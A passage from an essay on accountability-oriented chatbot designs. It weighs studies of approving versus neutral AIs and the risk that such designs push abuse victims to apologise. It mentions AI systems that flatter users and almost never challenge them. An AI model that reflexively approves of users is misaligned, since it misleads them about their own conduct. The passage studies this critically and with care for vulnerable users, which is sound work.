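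There is less evidence about distress. People in the three-week experiment felt better straight after conversations with the approving AI, but their emotional well-being over the whole period didn't differ between the three AIs. Ryu and colleagues' participants found the neutral AI uncomfortable at first, but still found their conversations with it more productive. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary adults with ordinary problems, but they don't show how someone in a crisis would react to a chatbot asking what she had done wrong. In the career trial, people who talked to the agent finished with a slightly weaker sense of purpose than those who filled in the survey. The agent almost never challenged them, so an AI conversation can have drawbacks unrelated to criticism.

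A stricter AI still knows only what the user tells it. Suppose two people each forget to give a friend a lift and ignore two calls, but only one admits to ignoring the calls. A chatbot that judges both by their own accounts will be harder on the honest one. If users learn this, they will leave out more. Asking for the facts before judging and telling the user what would change the verdict both reduce the problem, but neither removes it. An AI that always took the absent person's side would also make mistakes, because it would blame users who were in the right.

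These designs pose the most serious risk to people who have done nothing wrong. Someone whose partner screams at them for coming home ten minutes late may already believe that they caused it. Questions about their part in the quarrel could reinforce that belief, and a suggestion to apologise could send them back to a frightening situation where they are expected to apologise for more. The experiments provide almost no evidence about such people. Cheng and colleagues, for example, deliberately avoided clear-cut situations such as physical abuse.

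Dubois and colleagues suggest letting chatbots turn off their method when users explicitly want reassurance. That would protect some people, but it would also let Ruth ask for reassurance about Thursday. It would be better to base the decision on what happened. Before asking users to look for their own faults, a chatbot could ask what the other person did and whether the user is afraid of them. If the user is afraid, the chatbot should drop the exercise, say plainly that being late doesn't justify the screaming, and help the user find someone safe to talk to.

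The designs that add the most accountability also need the most care, because they can harm users who did nothing wrong. A shared replay like the one Zhang and colleagues built would show an abusive partner exactly what the other person had written about them. Even the harmless-sounding advice to write for someone who knows both people could lead a user to give an account of abuse to the abuser's brother. Developers should therefore test these designs on stories in which the user was blameless, and count every apology the AI encourages as a failure.
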